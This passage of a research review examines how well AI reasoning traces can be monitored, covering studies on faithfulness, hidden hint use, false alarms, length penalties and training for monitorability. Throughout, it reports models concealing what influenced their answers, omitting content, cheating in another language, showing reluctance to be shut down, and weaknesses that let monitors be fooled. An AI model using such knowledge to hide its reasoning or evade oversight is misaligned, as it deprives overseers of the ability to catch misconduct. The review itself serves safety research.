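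In one incident, OpenAI's system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Rein (2026), writing for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, cites this case in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*. He notes that recent incidents, including some in which models hacked other companies, left a lot of evidence in traces and logs. He concludes that current models still seem relatively bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers.

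Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives monitoring a more limited role. It argues that misaligned models pose little risk of catastrophe, first because they are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and second because of evidence about how the models behave. Safeguards that would limit the damage from a misaligned model come third, and monitoring the company's own use of its models is one of them.

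METR reviewed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they did not test the monitoring themselves.

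### Harder problems without written reasoning

The argument that models need to write out their reasoning applies to fewer tasks than it did in 2025. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. According to the underlying study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

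One of the institute's tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that earlier models could solve would take about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and results in mathematics may not apply to other work. But when a model can solve a problem without written working, a monitor can read its reasoning only if the model writes it out anyway.

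OpenAI expects this to continue. It found that models reason better without writing when initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI described the lack of such control as reassuring in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. By November, it had concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. Both OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond this kind of monitoring, according to draganover (2026) in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*.

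### What a longer trace adds

A longer trace gives a model more chances to mention what influenced it. It can also bring out attitudes that don't appear in short reasoning, as when Claude Sonnet 4 became more reluctant to be shut down. Consistently leaving something out is also harder in a long text. When AISI told models to omit particular content from their reasoning, recent models did better than earlier ones, but 凤凰网科技 reports that they still had trouble over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't measure how often models would omit something without being told to.

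Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, offer more direct evidence. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and ethics, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. They then changed how a small model, Qwen3-4B, reasoned. Four methods made it write less, and four made it reflect or explore more, for example by revising its answer.

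Methods that produced longer responses also produced more mentions of the cue (a correlation of 0.629) and more right answers (0.777). But with only eight methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be significant by the conventional test. The 95% confidence interval around 0.629 runs from about −0.14 to 0.92, so the true relationship between length and mentions of the cue could be strong or nonexistent.

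Even a precise correlation wouldn't show that length was responsible. Asking a model to criticise and revise its answer might lead it to identify the cue however much it writes. Another method collects several answers to the same question, which gives the model more chances to mention the cue even if each answer is no more likely to mention it. A better test would vary the length of the reasoning and keep the method the same.

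Yang and colleagues also report that longer responses tended to show less "scheming", their term for following a cue without mentioning it (a correlation of −0.630). They calculate scheming by multiplying the share of responses that don't mention the cue by the share of answers that switch to the cued option. Suppose a model mentions the cue half the time, and a method that produces longer responses cuts its switching rate from 30% to 20%. Its scheming score falls from 15% to 10%, even though it mentions the cue no more often than before. Lower scheming scores may therefore partly reflect better accuracy rather than more openness.

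### Why length is no guarantee

A model could admit in a single sentence that a colleague's suggestion influenced it, so even a short trace has room for the admission, and a long one can still lack it. Anthropic's earlier paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) showed that reasoning models can fail to mention a hint that influenced them, even in their extended reasoning. This is a failure of faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects what determined the answer.

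*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studied a related gap, in which a model mentions a hint in its reasoning but not in the answer it gives the user. Across ten open models, reasoning was about equally long whether or not this happened (the test statistic was 27, where 27.5 would mean no difference). Ten models are too few to rule out a modest difference. The comparison also concerns what models left out of their answers, so it can't show whether long traces are more faithful than short ones.

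Which text a monitor can read may matter more than how long the text is. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning traces and in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. A customer who receives only the answers would therefore miss nearly all the acknowledgments that a developer could read in the traces.

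Much of a long trace may also have little effect on the answer. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) had a model continue from successive points in its own traces, and looked for passages that changed the chance of reaching the trace's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. GPT-OSS-120B's traces on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, averaged 71 sentences, and 41.9% of the traces contained at least one such passage. After further training, the traces averaged 115 sentences, but more than half still had no such passage (the share with at least one was 45.5%, an increase well within the margin of error). The longer traces did contain more such passages in total, because the density of these passages hardly changed (29.0% before the training and 27.7% after it). Several passages with small effects could also add up to a large one, and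 an overseer can still learn something from a remark that has no effect on the answer.

The monitor can fail too, as Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*. Yang and colleagues' monitor had the opposite problem. For Qwen3-14B, it missed a cue's influence in only 2.3% of cases, but in 54.7% of cases it raised an alarm even though the model had kept its original answer. Some of those alarms may have been reasonable, since a model can discuss a cue at length before rejecting it.

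False alarms at that rate would overwhelm human reviewers. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 tasks involve misconduct, and the monitor flags nine of them along with half of the harmless tasks. Reviewers would have to search about 5,000 alarms to find nine real cases. Such a monitor could still be useful if each alarm only triggered another attempt by the model, which Korbak and colleagues mention as a response that takes few resources. Longer traces could lead to more false alarms, as they can for readers who look for wrong steps.

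### Does training for brevity hide anything?

A developer can reduce overthinking by training a model to write less, but a monitor then has less reasoning to read. Korbak and colleagues warned that a penalty on length might make models skip important steps, and OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) raised a similar concern. This concern applies to ordinary products too, because low effort settings often come from such penalties.

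Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three ways of shortening a model's reasoning:

- ThinkPrune cuts off every training response at a fixed limit, so a model loses reward only if it hasn't answered correctly by then.
- L1 states a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for writing more or less than that. The researchers tested targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.
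- A group length penalty rewards a correct response for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

The researchers trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using 15 combinations of model, method and target. They then tested the models on other kinds of questions.

To measure faithfulness, they asked whether a trace helps someone predict what the model will do next. Another model sees the first model's answer about one case, such as whether a patient has diabetes, and predicts its answer about a similar patient. It does this with and without the trace. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the trace provides:

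faithfulness = (accuracy with trace − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the trace and 79% with it, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations. L1 shortened Olmo3-7B's traces by about 70% and reduced its faithfulness score from 38.4% to about 21%. But the group penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65%, and its score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. ThinkPrune shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 42% and Olmo3-7B's by 29% without lowering either score.

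Faithfulness declined mainly because the models' answers became less consistent. Before training, Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its traces. After L1 training with the middle target, it answered yes about half the time for patients with slightly raised glucose and a quarter of the time for those with normal glucose. It still named glucose as the main risk in its traces, but the traces no longer helped much in predicting its answers. Its faithfulness score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. Across all 15 combinations, changes in faithfulness correlated much more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

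In these experiments, training a model to be brief often made it more erratic, even though Hägele and colleagues found that a model's longer attempts at a question tend to be less consistent than its shorter ones. Erratic behavior makes a model harder to oversee even if it isn't hiding anything, because the overseer can't use its stated reasons to predict what it will do in the next case.

### What a monitor can still see

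Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured monitorability separately, using a test design from *Monitoring Monitorability*. They added something to the question that might sway the model and checked whether its answer changed. A monitor then judged, from the trace alone, whether the addition had influenced the answer. The score rises when the monitor catches real influences and falls when it reports false ones.

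In one set of questions, the model learned about a user's opinions, for example from emails or browsing history, and might adjust its advice to please the user. Shortening the reasoning by up to 70% never lowered the monitorability score by more than 0.08. Even in the shortest traces, the model usually began by summarising the user's profile and then related its answer to the user's views.

The other set had 150 medical questions with a misleading cue, such as a sentence claiming that most of the doctor's colleagues favor a particular wrong answer. Most of the trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. With the 512-token target, however, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue. The monitor classified 40% of its responses that gave the cued answer as ignoring the cue, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B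 more often presented the colleagues' opinion as agreeing with its own medical argument, so its responses gave the monitor no sign that the opinion had caused the answer.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that monitorability depends on how much training has shortened a model's reasoning, not on how long the reasoning is. After ThinkPrune training with a 512-token target, Olmo3-7B wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B but scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. Across all combinations, relative shortening correlated with the loss in monitorability at 0.68.

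The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive but limited. Olmo3-7B and Qwen3-8B are different models, and one may mention influences less often than the other regardless of how long its traces are. All the big losses also came from one method at its most extreme target. The group penalty shortened Qwen3-4B's traces by 75% on the prediction tasks but was not among the exceptions on the medical questions. Unless it shortened the medical traces much less, the way a developer applies the pressure must matter as well as the amount.

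Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite two earlier studies of length penalties, which also disagreed. One found that the penalties made models harder to monitor in simple artificial tasks. The other found no consistent effect, although some of its models learned to cheat while reasoning in Chinese.

The results suggest that a limit that discourages only the longest responses could reduce overthinking without losing much oversight. In truncation probes, most tokens came after the position where accuracy was highest. If models tend to mention what influenced them near the beginning, as they did with the user's profile, such a limit could keep the remarks needed for monitoring. ThinkPrune works this way and did comparatively little damage. But Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested small models on single questions, and an agent could make a decisive remark hours into a task.

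### Training a model to be easier to monitor

A developer could try to repair the damage from brevity instead of limiting it. Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, then trained it again to make its traces more informative. They scored each trace for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning the answer required) and legibility (whether a person can follow it), using measures from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). Another model rated both from 0 to 4, and the final score was the square root of their product, so a complete but unreadable trace would get 0.

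The repair training rewards a trace for making the answer that followed it more likely than the model's other traces for the same question do. For an answer one token long, the reward is

log(probability of the answer given its own trace / average probability given each trace)

Suppose a model writes four traces for a question. An answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the other three, for an average of 0.35. The reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the answer is equally likely after all four traces, the traces don't help predict it and the reward is zero.

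A model could also earn this reward by giving ordinary words private meanings, which would defeat the purpose. Anwar and colleagues therefore limited how much training could change the answers that follow from a given trace. They did not use a monitor's verdicts as a reward, because the model might learn to satisfy that particular monitor.

On GPQA Diamond, the first round of training had lowered the average score from 3.79 to 3.48. The repair recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the token savings. On MMLU-Pro, a set of questions in many subjects, it recovered 42% and kept 82%. On the AIME mathematics problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss and gave up 27.5% of the savings, so it did no better than moving the model about a quarter of the way back to its original length and score. The losses were small to begin with, and a complete, readable trace doesn't prove that a monitor would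 catch misconduct.

Anwar and colleagues came closer to testing that with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model whose reasoning they had not shortened. Two monitors read the beginnings of the model's reasoning traces on three sets of harmful requests and predicted whether each response would be safe. The researchers averaged each monitor's success rates on safe and unsafe responses, so guessing would score 50%. After the extra training, the monitors' scores rose by 3 to 11 percentage points, but the best was still only 74.6%.
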